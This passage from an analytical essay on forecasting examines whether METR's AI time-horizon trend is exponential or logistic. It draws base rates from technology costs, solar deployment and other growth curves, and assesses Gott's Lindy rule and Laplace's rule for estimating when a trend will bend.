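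Ge and colleagues also offered a reason why growth might soon slow. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of the reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. Ge and colleagues treat reasoning as a separate technology that multiplies the ability of the base model, and each of the two follows its own S-curve. The inflection point is 21 November 2024 for the base model and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. They prove that a product of S-curves like these can grow roughly exponentially and then level off once the last component does. On this account, reasoning kept the trend going as growth in the base model's ability began to slow, and the trend would need another breakthrough of similar size to continue.

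This argument is reasonable because we cannot establish from past horizons that another breakthrough will follow. Ge and colleagues said they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they described continued exponential growth as plausible.

Their evidence for the logistic curve was how closely it fitted the horizons.

| Curve | Mean squared error |
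|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 27.37 |
| Base model and reasoning, both logistic | 203.69 |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 |
| Base model and reasoning, both flexible splines | 511.80 |
| Base model and reasoning, both exponential | 2,874.67 |

These errors make sense only if they are in squared minutes, so a typical miss was about five minutes for the single logistic curve and 18 minutes for METR's exponential.

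Ge and colleagues themselves call the comparison unfair. They measured every error on the same data they had used for fitting, and some of their models have more adjustable parameters than METR's. The fitting criteria also differed. The single logistic curve was fitted by minimising the error shown in the table, METR's exponential by minimising errors in the logarithm of the horizon, and the two-part models by maximising the probability of the results on individual tasks. The table has no exponential fitted in the same way as the curve with the lowest error. Even a fair comparison on these data would have favoured the logistic curve, because an exponential is a logistic curve with an infinite ceiling, so the best logistic fit, which can also have a finite ceiling, can't have a larger error.

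### Fitting minutes or fitting logarithms

Fitting a curve to raw horizons rather than their logarithms has a large effect on the result. A least-squares fit minimizes the sum of squared errors, so the last few models, which have the longest horizons, almost entirely determine a fit to raw horizons. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds, according to a review on the blog emptysqua.re. A curve that made it ten times too long would miss by 18 seconds and add 0.09 squared minutes to the sum. A curve that missed GPT-5's horizon of two hours and 17 minutes by only 10% would add about 188, or roughly 2,000 times as much.

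A rough reconstruction of Ge and colleagues' curve describes 2025 well but the earlier exponential growth very badly. It is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 200 minutes and an inflection point on 6 June 2025, and it passes within 15 minutes of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50-minute horizon. Traced back to February 2019, it gives GPT-2 a horizon of less than a thousandth of a second, which is at least 2,000 times too short. This miss adds only about 0.001 to a total squared error of around 410.

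In a fit to logarithms, an error of a factor of two counts the same in 2019 as in 2025. This suits time horizons, whose measurement errors are roughly proportional to their size. By this standard, METR's exponential did not fit badly. Even if its whole error in the table had come from the four newest models, whose horizons were an hour and a half or more, it would have missed each by about 36 minutes, which is less than the uncertainty in the measurements.

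Fitting raw values is right when errors have the same absolute size everywhere, as with a scale that is accurate to a gram at any load. Fitting logarithms can hide a recent change in the growth rate, because it gives models from 2019 as much influence as recent ones. Fitting the recent models separately, still in logarithms, solves this problem.

### The implied ceiling and what happened next

METR's measurements from around 6 June 2025 give the approximate level at the inflection point, and the fitted ceiling is twice that level. OpenAI's o3, released that April, had a horizon of one hour 32 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, released in July, had a horizon of one hour 50 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. Doubling these gives a ceiling between three hours four minutes and three hours 40 minutes, or roughly three hours 20 minutes.

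Later models went well beyond it. The first three horizons in the table come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces figures from METR's data file. The last comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week (taken here as 40 hours).

| Model | 50% time horizon (95% interval) | Multiple of the fitted ceiling | Multiple if the ceiling is raised by 55% |
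|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | about 40 hours | 12 | 8 |

The last column adjusts for METR's change of tasks in January 2026, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Ge and colleagues used the older results, so some of the excess in the third column may come from the new tasks. The adjustment is crude because the change affected each model differently. According to Cotra, Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached a horizon of about five hours on the old tasks.

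METR had published its results for Claude Opus 4.5 in December and for GPT-5.2 on 4 February, five days before the date on the preprint. Both estimates were above the fitted ceiling, but their intervals extended down to it, so neither result was enough on its own to refute the curve. The result for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added on 20 February, was enough, because the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, is slightly above even the raised ceiling of five hours ten minutes.

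The two-part model's projection stayed close to METR's exponential a little longer, until about July 2026, when it began to level off. A horizon that doubled every seven months from GPT-5's would reach only about seven hours by then. Reasoning would have passed its inflection point in June and could contribute at most one further doubling, so a horizon of 40 hours is hard to reconcile with this model too.

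*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives Ge and colleagues' paper first place in a mock hall of fame for wrongly identified sigmoids. That is a little harsh, because the essay treats their curve as a prediction and they had said it was not one. But their abstract did state that the data did not support exponential growth, even over short periods. The version for the ICML machine-learning conference, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, repeats this claim and turns the original title's question into an assertion. The claim is much stronger than saying that exponential forecasts are fragile, and results from the next few models contradicted it.

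The weaker claim, that forecasts from fitted curves are fragile, has held up better. Cotra noted that the 2019–2025 trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours, the simple exponential was too low by about one doubling and the logistic ceiling by more than three and a half, so adding a ceiling made this forecast more fragile.

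### Fitting curves before the bend

Fitting a curve is still worth doing, provided that the forecaster reports what the data cannot determine. When a quantity's errors are proportional to its size, the forecaster should fit its logarithm, once over the whole record and once over the recent part. If the two growth rates differ, k has not been constant, and any ceiling calculated by assuming that it was is doubtful.

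A forecaster can try a series of ceilings, such as two, ten, 100 and 1,000 times the present level, plus no ceiling at all. For each one, the forecaster fits the growth rate and starting level, then keeps the ceiling if the remaining errors are no larger than measurement noise would produce. The forecaster can then publish the range of ceilings that remain instead of the single best one. Before the bend, this range usually has a lower limit but no upper limit. The implied dates for the bend can still be fairly close together, because even a much higher ceiling delays it by only a few doubling times.

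Forecasters can also test a method by hiding the later points, predicting them from the earlier ones, and measuring the errors in logarithms. Repeating this with several cut-off dates also exposes the false inflection points that Sandberg and colleagues found. If each fit places the bend close to its own cut-off, the estimated bend mostly reflects where the data end. Fifteen models allow only a few such tests, so it also helps to record the forecast and compare it with the next models released. Ge and colleagues recommended such a comparison as more data became available.

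When only one early estimate of the ceiling is available, Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating it as a lower bound. COVID-19 forecasts support this suggestion. One peer-reviewed forecast they cite, from July 2020, predicted 14.12 million total infections worldwide, but the eventual count was at least ten times higher. They also describe how the forecaster Theodore Modis fits the curve several times with different weights on the data points and keeps the highest ceiling.

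They make an exception when damping is likely to set in quickly, in which case they would treat the fitted ceiling as an upper bound. A logistic curve slows gradually and still has a doubling to go at its inflection point, but a quantity that meets its limit abruptly may stop well short of doubling. Neither rule is guaranteed to hold, and the only certain lower bound on the ceiling is the level already reached. Choosing between the rules requires knowing what will cause the damping, which can't be learned from the growth curve.

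## What past growth curves show

A record that stops before the bend contains little information about the bend, but forecasters can study other records whose later years are already known. These provide a base rate, meaning how often or how soon something happened in comparable cases. The best evidence is on technology costs, because two research teams made thousands of forecasts from old data and checked them against the later figures.

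### Forecasting technology costs

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared six formulas for predicting the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They tested each formula by hiding the later costs and predicting them from the earlier ones, a method called hindcasting. Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles, did best. A general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time, was close behind. The two laws give almost the same forecasts when production grows exponentially, as it roughly did for nearly every technology.

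A formula that combined Moore's and Wright's laws fitted past costs well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. Agreement between the two laws' forecasts is not very reassuring either. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that when one law forecasts too much progress, the other usually does too, and by a similar amount.

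Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors ought to be. Their model is a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of a technology's cost, then

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the drift, or average change per year, which is negative when costs fall, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. The shocks persist, so if a shortage raises the cost this year, next year's change starts from the higher cost. A forecast from a fitted straight line instead assumes that the increase is temporary and the cost will return to the line.

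To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond started from the latest cost and extended the average yearly change of the previous m years. New shocks will push the cost away from this forecast. Each has variance K², so τ years of them contribute τK². The estimated drift is also wrong, because the m past changes contained shocks of their own. Its variance is K²/m, and projecting it over τ years multiplies the error by τ and the variance by τ². Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add up:

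error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

New shocks cause more of the forecast error when the forecast horizon, τ, is shorter than the m years of past data, and error in the estimated slope causes more when it is longer. If yearly shocks have a standard deviation of K, a ten-year forecast has a variance of 30K² with five years of data and 15K² with 20 years. Forecasters must also estimate K, which widens the range further when m is small.

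Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, each using only the five latest yearly changes. The errors grew with τ at about the predicted rate, but the average squared error was roughly double what the formula predicted, probably because shocks are correlated, with a good year tending to follow a good year. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this with one extra parameter, which they set to 0.63 to match the observed errors. This adjustment is partly ad hoc, because the correlation estimated from the individual series was much weaker, around 0.25. The higher value may be compensating for changes in the drift, which the model leaves out.

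The forecasts had no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast. Occasional bends would produce this pattern, but few of the series were long enough to test it. The errors also shrank as Farmer and Lafond used more years of history, up to 16. If the trends had changed slope often, the older data would have made the forecasts worse.

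### A worked example

Farmer and Lafond applied their method to solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. They had 33 years of price changes, with μ = −0.10 and K = 0.15. For a forecast of 2025, τ is 12, and the central estimate is 0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 12), or about $0.25 per watt in 2013 dollars.

The variance factor is 12 + 12²/33, or 16.4, so the standard deviation of the error in the logarithm is 0.15 × √16.4, or 0.61. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations each way, a factor of 3.3, and runs from $0.08 to $0.81. Allowing for streaks raises the standard deviation to 0.82 and widens the range to $0.05–$1.23.

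Modules sold for about $0.09 per watt at the end of 2025, according to an industry report that Human Progress quotes. That is roughly $0.065 in 2013 dollars, or about a quarter of the central estimate. It is outside the narrower range but inside the wider one. The trend steepened, with prices falling about twice as fast as before.

Some of that fall may not last. IEA PVPS's *A Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2025* (2026) reports that Chinese module prices are more than 60% below their 2023 level and that manufacturers' cumulative losses are nearly $5 billion. In the United States, where trade barriers keep prices high, the median price was $0.385 per watt in October 2026, according to Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026), a little above the central forecast after adjusting for inflation. The forecast was therefore about right for US prices but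 much too high for Chinese ones.

Modules are also only part of the cost of solar electricity. Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from household solar systems would cost six cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and two cents in 2030, with an error range of 0.4 to 11 cents for 2030. PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* reports that large solar plants, which are usually cheaper than household systems, averaged 4.4 cents in 2025, up from 4.3 the year before. The 2030 cost may still fall within that wide range, but two cents looks optimistic.

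### Solar power as a forecasting record

Solar power installation is the best-known case of forecasters predicting a bend too early. Green Car Reports (2017) described a chart, tweeted in May 2017 by the researcher Auke Hoekstra, of the solar forecasts in the International Energy Agency's (IEA) yearly World Energy Outlook since 2002. Yearly additions kept climbing, while each new forecast started near the latest level and stayed almost flat. In 2012 the IEA expected solar to generate 550 terawatt-hours in 2030. Solar generation passed that figure by 2018, according to the World Resources Institute, and reached about 2,800 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026).

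The IEA explained its caution in *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?*, an article that followed its 2018 Outlook. Solar additions had grown by 27% a year for five years, to 97 gigawatts (GW) in 2017, and at that rate they would exceed 2,100 GW in 2030. But the combined policy goals of the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and India required only about 70 GW a year. The IEA warned that the market might stagnate or decline without stronger government support.

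Growth of 27% a year from 97 GW gives 656 GW for 2025, and the research firm BloombergNEF (BNEF) counts 655. The match is partly luck, since other counts for 2025 range from 605 to 664 GW and the same extrapolation was about 30% too high in 2022. But it was far better than expecting additions to stagnate, and cautious assumptions about policy don't fully excuse the IEA's low solar projections. Researchers at LUT University checked every Outlook from 1993 to 2022 and reported in pv magazine that the projections of total energy demand were largely right, but those for solar were far too low. Even a 2022 scenario for reaching net-zero emissions had yearly solar additions peaking at 657 GW in 2040, a level the world practically reached in 2025.

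Growth in annual solar additions then stopped. In December 2025, BNEF forecast that additions would slip to 649 GW in 2026, the first fall in records going back to 2000 (Energy Connects, *Global Solar Growth Set to Slow for First Time, BNEF Says*, 2025). By 30 November 2026, it had cut the forecast to 556 GW, 15% below the 2025 total. The IEA expects 547 GW (Øvrebø, *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*, 2026).

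The main cause is China, which replaced guaranteed prices for new solar plants with competitive auctions in June 2025. Developers rushed to finish before the deadline and installed 93 GW in May alone, according to Carbon Brief's *Chart*. Some of those plants would otherwise have counted towards later totals, so the fall in 2026 exaggerates the change in the underlying trend. BNEF forecast the bend a year ahead because it knew about the policy changes and saturated markets, which the growth curve alone would not have revealed.

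The IEA and BNEF both expect growth to resume, but slowly. Øvrebø gives their 2030 forecasts as 632 GW and 658 GW respectively, about 30% of what 27% yearly growth would have produced. If they are right, extrapolating from 2017 will have worked very well for eight years but given about three times the actual figure for 2030. The IEA will have been right in its article to doubt the extrapolated figure for 2030, although it misjudged almost everything before that.

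Whether solar's growth curve has bent also depends on the measure. Yearly additions are falling, but the world's total capacity, which passed 3,000 GW in early 2026, will still grow by about 18% this year, down from roughly 28% last year. The IEA forecasts 3,600 GW of additions from 2026 to 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). That is about 600 GW a year, so total capacity would grow linearly.

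Enthusiasts have misjudged solar as well. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes deployment as growing at the same rate every year, but growth in yearly additions fell from 85% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026). Farmer and Lafond calculated that solar would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if it kept growing 42.5% a year, though they cautioned that production strays from exponential growth more than cost does. Their trend implied a share of about 10% by 2025. The actual share was around 3%, even though solar modules became cheaper faster than the cost trend suggested.

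### Oil, population, aircraft and chips

The table compares solar with other well-known growth curves. A bend can be missing from the forecast column because nobody prominent saw it coming.

| Quantity | Growth before | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly solar additions | 27% a year, 2012–2017 | Possible stagnation or decline after 2017 | Nearly sevenfold growth by 2025, then a fall of about 15% |
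| World oil output | About 7% a year, 1950–1973 | Peak around 2000, later revised to before 2010 | Growth of about 1% a year since 1973, with no peak by 2025 |
| US population | 3% a year until 1860, 2% by 1910 | Fastest growth in 1914 and a ceiling of 197 million | 203 million in 1970 and 331 million in 2020 |
| Airspeed record | Doubling every 13 years, 1920–1965 | No well-known forecast of a bend | 6% higher by 1976 and unchanged since |
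| Processor clock speed | Doubling every two years, 1993–2004 | Continued growth, to over 11 GHz in 2010 | Under 4 GHz in 2010 and about 6 GHz by 2024 |
| Transistors per chip | Doubling about every two years | Repeated predictions of an end | Still doubling about every two years from 2004 to 2021 |
| AI time horizon | Doubling every seven months, 2019–2025 | A wall in November 2024 and a plateau in August 2025 | Doubling times of under four months after each call |

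In 1956 the Shell geologist M. King Hubbert forecast that US oil output would peak between 1965 and 1970, and that world output would peak around 2000. US output did peak in 1970, but shale took it past that record in 2018. In 1998 Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère argued in *Scientific American* that world output of conventional oil would start to fall within ten years. They were close to right, since the IEA later dated the peak in conventional crude to 2008. But total world output has risen from about 75 million barrels a day to more than 100 million, largely because of shale, oil sands and other unconventional sources.

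Oil's exponential growth ended in the 1970s, when prices soared and consumers began to economise. If the bend means a lasting drop in the growth rate, it came in 1973, but if it means a peak, it has not happened yet.

Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed, biologists at Johns Hopkins University, fitted a logistic curve to the US censuses from 1790 to 1910 and published it in 1920. Its inflection point fell four years after their last census, which is the pattern Sandberg and colleagues found in early fits. The curve was still within about 3% of the census in 1930, 1940 and 1950, partly because low birth rates and little immigration in the 1930s slowed growth as the curve predicted. By 1950 Pearl and Reed had a better track record than most forecasters ever achieve, but the baby boom then pushed the population 20 million above their curve by 1960.

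The airspeed record rose from 313 km/h in 1920 to 3,332 km/h in 1965. At that growth rate, it would have passed the speed of a satellite in low orbit, about 28,000 km/h, around 2005. An engineer in 1965 could have worked out that the trend had to end by then, since an aircraft moving that fast no longer needs wings to stay up. The trend ended almost immediately after 1965. The rocket-powered X-15 reached 7,274 km/h in 1967, but a bomber carried it aloft, so it doesn't count towards the record for jet aircraft.

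Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, is the opposite of the solar case because the industry expected growth that didn't happen. Its 2001 technology roadmap projected chips running above 11 GHz by 2010, but in 2004 Intel abandoned its plan for a 4 GHz Pentium. Faster clocks had begun to produce more heat than engineers could remove cheaply. Transistors kept shrinking, and chipmakers used the extra ones to put several processors on each chip. The number of transistors rose from 125 million in Intel's Pentium 4 of 2004 to 57 billion in Apple's M1 Max of 2021. The chip industry therefore provides precedents both for a trend that stalls and for one that continues.

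### Calls of an AI slowdown

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic, and much of the press concluded that AI progress was stalling. The reports were about one method, training larger models on more text, and they may well have been accurate. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and its reception was muted.

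By February 2025, reasoning models had become the main source of progress. The time horizon doubled about every 3.8 months between the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that month and the release of GPT-5 less than six months later.

Many people had expected GPT-5 to be a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and after its release on 7 August 2025 a number of commentators again argued that progress was levelling off. They had some grounds, since GPT-5's horizon was only about one and a half times that of o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. That step corresponds to a doubling time of six and a half months, slower than the recent pace but no slower than the trend since 2019. The leap from GPT-4 also looked smaller than it was because users had already seen the models in between.

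The horizon on METR's revised tasks doubled about every 3.4 months between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which was released six months later. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is so uncertain that this comparison alone is also consistent with a doubling time of ten months. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours makes such a slow pace very unlikely. The logistic fit by Ge and colleagues can count as another premature call of a bend, though they did not offer it as a forecast.

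These episodes show that a disappointing release is weak evidence of a bend in the overall trend. They are much less useful for predicting when AI progress will slow, because they all come from one trend over about fifteen months.

### Selection effects

In a base rate, the solar record should count as one trend that outlasted its forecasters, not as twenty years of evidence that bends don't come when experts expect them. If forecasters predict a bend every year and the trend lasts for twenty years, they will be wrong about twenty times, however sensible each forecast was. The number of failures mostly reflects how long the trend lasted and how often people published. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives third place to United Nations projections that falling birth rates would soon level off, and these also count as one case for the same reason.

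People also remember forecasts that failed in an amusing way. Hoekstra's chart starts in 2002 and shows only underestimates. Breakthrough Institute's *Solar Power* describes misses in both directions in the longer record of the US Energy Information Administration. The agency's first outlook, in 1979, expected solar to become a mainstream source sooner than it did, though its figure for 2020 was not far off. In 2010 the agency forecast that solar would supply 0.03% of US electricity by 2035, but within a few years the actual share was many times higher.

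People tend to notice trends that have already lasted a long time, so estimates based on well-known trends overstate how long trends usually last. Suppose every trend has the same chance of ending each year and lasts ten years on average. If people notice only the trends that reach 20 years, they will notice about one in seven. Those trends will last 30 years on average, three times the average for all trends.

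The statistical studies have a milder version of this problem. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen significantly over the whole record. A forecaster in the middle of the record would not have known which technologies would qualify. Nuclear power, whose cost rose, was among the 13 they left out. About three-quarters of the 53 are chemicals, and many of those series stop in 1972 because the data come from a book published that year. Those series therefore exclude the oil shock of 1973, which made the industry's main raw material much more expensive and would have made the forecasts less accurate.

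### Building a base rate

The table can support almost any base rate, depending on the question. None of its forecasts of a coming bend got the date right, which suggests ignoring such forecasts, although adding Hubbert's forecast for the United States gives one success. But in four of the seven trends (oil, population, airspeed and clock speed), the growth rate eventually fell by more than half for at least a decade, and solar may soon be the fifth. Both counts are correct, but neither is a probability that AI progress will bend in the next two years.

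To estimate that probability, a forecaster should first define what counts as a bend and over what period, for example a growth rate that halves within two years and stays down for at least two more. The forecaster should then choose the comparison group by a rule that ignores the outcome, such as every series in a database that had grown steadily for seven years at some chosen date. This rule includes trends that ended early, which are rarely written about. Each trend should count once, however many forecasts people made about it. A trend that was still running when the data ended has an unknown lifetime, and leaving it out would make lifetimes look too short.

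The forecaster can then repeat the count with other reasonable groups, such as only computer hardware or only quantities that grew more than tenfold. If the results range from 5% to 40%, that range is the base rate, and an average would hide how much the result depends on the choice of group.

No one has established a typical lifetime for an exponential trend. Farmer and Lafond's data can't provide one, because most of their series end when the records stop, not when the trend ended. The evidence on the size of forecasting errors is much stronger. Their 6,391 forecasts overlap heavily and so amount to far fewer independent tests, but Farmer and Lafond accounted for this by running the same procedure on simulated data. They also repeated the analysis 10,000 times, each time dropping a random half of the technologies, and the errors still grew with the forecasting horizon in the same way.

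Applying those errors to AI still means extrapolating beyond the data. The fastest improvement among the 53 technologies was in DNA sequencing, whose cost fell at a logarithmic rate of 0.84 a year. METR's time horizon grew at 1.2 a year if it doubled every seven months, and at 2.3 a year if it doubled every 3.6 months, the latest figure. The time horizon also measures task length rather than cost. Technologies that improved faster had larger shocks, so AI forecasts should probably have wider ranges than most.

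DNA sequencing is the closest match to AI in speed of growth, and its yearly shocks had a standard deviation of 0.83. If AI horizons are equally erratic, a two-year forecast from seven years of data has a standard deviation of 0.83 × √(2 + 2²/7), or 1.33. That is a factor of 3.8 in either direction, or 1.9 doublings, and runs of unusually fast or slow years would widen it. Even if the underlying growth rate never changed, the date at which AI crosses a given threshold would be uncertain by about seven months in either direction at the latest pace, and by more than a year at the older pace.

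## Estimating the time left when the mechanism is unknown

Even without a typical lifetime or a model of what will end a trend, a forecaster knows how long the trend has lasted. Under some strong assumptions, that age is enough to calculate the chance of a bend in any future period.

### Gott's argument

*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) quotes the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott's account of how he found the method. Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He reasoned that nothing was special about the date of his visit, so there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's life. At the start of that middle half, the Wall's future would be three times as long as its past, and at the end it would be a third as long. Gott therefore told a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting between two years eight months and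 24 years more. It fell 20 years later, and Gott published the method in *Nature* as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993).

Suppose a process has present age a and total life T. If the present is equally likely to be any moment of that life, then a/T is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The process lasts at least t longer if T is at least a + t, or in other words if a/T is no more than a/(a + t). The chance of this is

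P(lasts at least t longer) = a/(a + t)

When t equals a, the chance is one half, so the median remaining life equals the present age. This is the Lindy rule. According to *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023), the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named it after an anecdote, set in Lindy's delicatessen, about comedians' careers. The same formula gives a 95% chance that the remaining life is between 1/39 of the present age and 39 times the present age.

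The derivation assumes that the present is a random moment in the process's life and that the forecaster knows nothing else about how long such processes last. The same formula follows from a prior with no built-in time scale, in which the probability density of the total life T falls as 1/T² whether T is measured in days or centuries. Reaching age a rules out every shorter life, and the probability that the process lasts at least another t is then a/(a + t). The hazard, meaning the chance per unit of time that the process ends, is always one divided by its age.

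### Seven years of AI progress

In May 2026 Scott Alexander applied the rule to AI in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, as a default for people who don't trust more detailed models. He dated the trend from 2019, which made it seven years old. The rule then gives a 7/(7 + 2), or 78%, chance that the trend will continue for at least two more years without bending. The 95% range for the time left is about two months to 273 years.

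Alexander wrote that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", but seven years is the median. The mean is infinite, because the probability that the trend lasts another t years falls too slowly as t grows. The mean remaining life is about 19 years if we count only the next 100 years and 51 years if we count the next 10,000, and it keeps rising as the period gets longer.

The forecast depends on whether the rule sets the mean or the median remaining life equal to the age, since Ord shows that no single distribution can do both at every age. If the mean always equals the age, the chance of lasting t longer is the square of the Lindy formula. A seven-year-old trend then has a median of 2.9 years left and a 40% chance of bending within two years. Alexander's 22% is correct for the median version, which is also the version that Gott's argument supports.

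### When the clock starts

The formula has only one input besides the forecast period, and for AI that input is debatable.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 and median remaining life | Chance of a bend within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, when deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, took off | 14 years | 12.5% |
| 2017, the essay's date for OpenAI's GPT-1 | 9 years | 18% |
| 2019, the release of GPT-2, the first model in METR's trend | 7 years | 22% |
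| 2024, when METR's trend appears to have steepened | about 2 years | 50% |

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* calls the 2019 date somewhat arbitrary. Its rule measures a trend's age from the last time the trend changed shape, which favours a later date. If the trend really steepened in 2024, its age counts from then, and the chance of another change within two years is about even.

Gott's argument doesn't distinguish a slowdown from a speed-up, and the change in 2024 was a speed-up. If the trend's age is measured from 2024, 50% is therefore the chance that the present growth rate changes in either direction, and the chance of a downward bend is lower. A forecaster who keeps the 2019 date has to define the trend loosely enough that a near-halving of the doubling time doesn't count as its end.

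*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends choosing several plausible start dates and averaging the results. The dates 2012, 2019 and 2024 give an average of 28%. Another approach uses the whole record and counts the changes in it. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, estimate the chance of no event in the next t years, after S events in a fixed period of T years, as

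(1 + t/T)^−(S + 1)

This is the Lindy rule when no events have occurred. If the slope has changed once in seven years, it gives a 40% chance of another change, in either direction, within two years.

### Laplace's rule and constant hazards

Pierre-Simon Laplace reached a similar rule two centuries ago by considering draws from an urn that holds an unknown mixture of black and white balls. If every proportion is equally likely at first, and n draws (with each ball put back) have all been white, the chance that the next is black is 1/(n + 2). If each year of unbroken growth counts as a white draw, a trend that has lasted seven years has a one-in-nine chance of bending in the next year and a 20% chance of bending within two years. Its median remaining life is n + 1 years, or eight.

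The small difference from the Lindy rule comes from counting in whole years. Sevilla and Erdil give the example of a region that has had no earthquakes for ten years. Laplace's rule gives a 67% chance of another quiet decade if the unit is a decade and 52% if it is a year. As the unit shrinks, the chance approaches the Lindy rule's 50%. Counting the AI trend in months instead of years likewise raises the two-year chance of a bend from 20% to 22%.

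Laplace's rule also gives a 50% chance that the event will happen in the first period, before any observations. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that in 2003 this would have meant even odds that the Gherkin, a new London skyscraper, would collapse within a year. The post replaces 1/(n + 2) with 1/(n + M + 2), choosing M so that the chance in the first year is reasonable. If one in ten comparable trends bends in its first year, M is 8, and a seven-year-old trend has an 11% chance of bending within two years, about half the figure from Laplace's rule. The correction has the same effect as adding M years to the trend's age, so a base rate from past trends can matter as much as the start date.

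If the forecaster knows the hazard and it is constant, a trend's age has no effect on its expected time left, just as a radioactive atom's age has no effect on its chance of decaying in the next year. A trend with a 10% chance of ending each year has a 19% chance of ending within the next two years, whether it is one year old or fifty.

When the hazard is constant but unknown, a trend's age matters again because it is evidence about the hazard. A trend with a high hazard would probably have ended already, so each year of survival makes a low hazard more credible, even though the hazard itself does not change. Ord shows that if every hazard between zero and some maximum is equally likely at first, the forecast approaches the Lindy rule as the trend ages.

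Ord extends this to hazards that rise with age, which seem plausible for a trend that is using up money, electricity or data. His results and the simpler rules give these figures for a seven-year-old trend.

| What the forecaster assumes | Median remaining life | Chance of a bend within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness drifts up and down at random until it falls below a minimum | 21 years | 12% |
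| Known constant hazard of 10% a year | 6.6 years | 19% |
| Laplace's rule, counted in years | 8 years | 20% |
| Constant hazard of unknown size | 7 years | 22% |
| Hazard of unknown size that rises in proportion to age | 2.9 years | 40% |

If the hazard rises exponentially, as it does for people in later life, the Lindy effect disappears, and the older a trend is, the less time it has left. So even someone who treats AI progress as a black box has to decide whether the risk of a bend is growing, and that decision can nearly double the estimate.

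### Caves's critique and the replies

Caves accepts that half of all processes now in progress are in the first half of their lives. He objects that this is useful only to someone who doesn't know a process's age. Once the age is known, the process should be compared with others that reached the same age, and how much longer those last depends on what kind of process they are. In one of his examples, a prisoner is locked in a room with a timer that releases poison gas after 30 minutes, and 20 minutes have passed. Gott's formula gives a two-thirds chance of surviving at least ten more minutes, though the prisoner knows that the gas will come in exactly ten. For a woman celebrating her 50th birthday, the formula gives a one-in-three chance of living past 150.

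Caves also offered Gott a bet. In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department, and six were more than ten years old. By Gott's formula, each of the six had an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet $1,000 on each that it would not, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined. Caves reported in a 2008 follow-up, *Predicting future duration from present age*, that all six dogs had died.

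Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, replied that the formula applies to a dog chosen at random or to the whole sample, and that the oldest dogs are special by definition. He also pointed to the formula's record on the 313 heads of state and government in power on the day his 1993 paper appeared. By 2003, 312 of these cases were settled, and the 95% range had been right for 295 of them (94.6%).

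Ord explains why this record is weaker support than it looks. If we estimated everyone's remaining life as equal to their present age, once in every year of their lives, exactly half of the estimates would be too low and half too high, whatever the pattern of lifetimes. But the individual estimates would be terrible, giving infants far too little time and the elderly far too much. The rule is always well calibrated over a large enough collection of random moments, but it is accurate only for some kinds of process.

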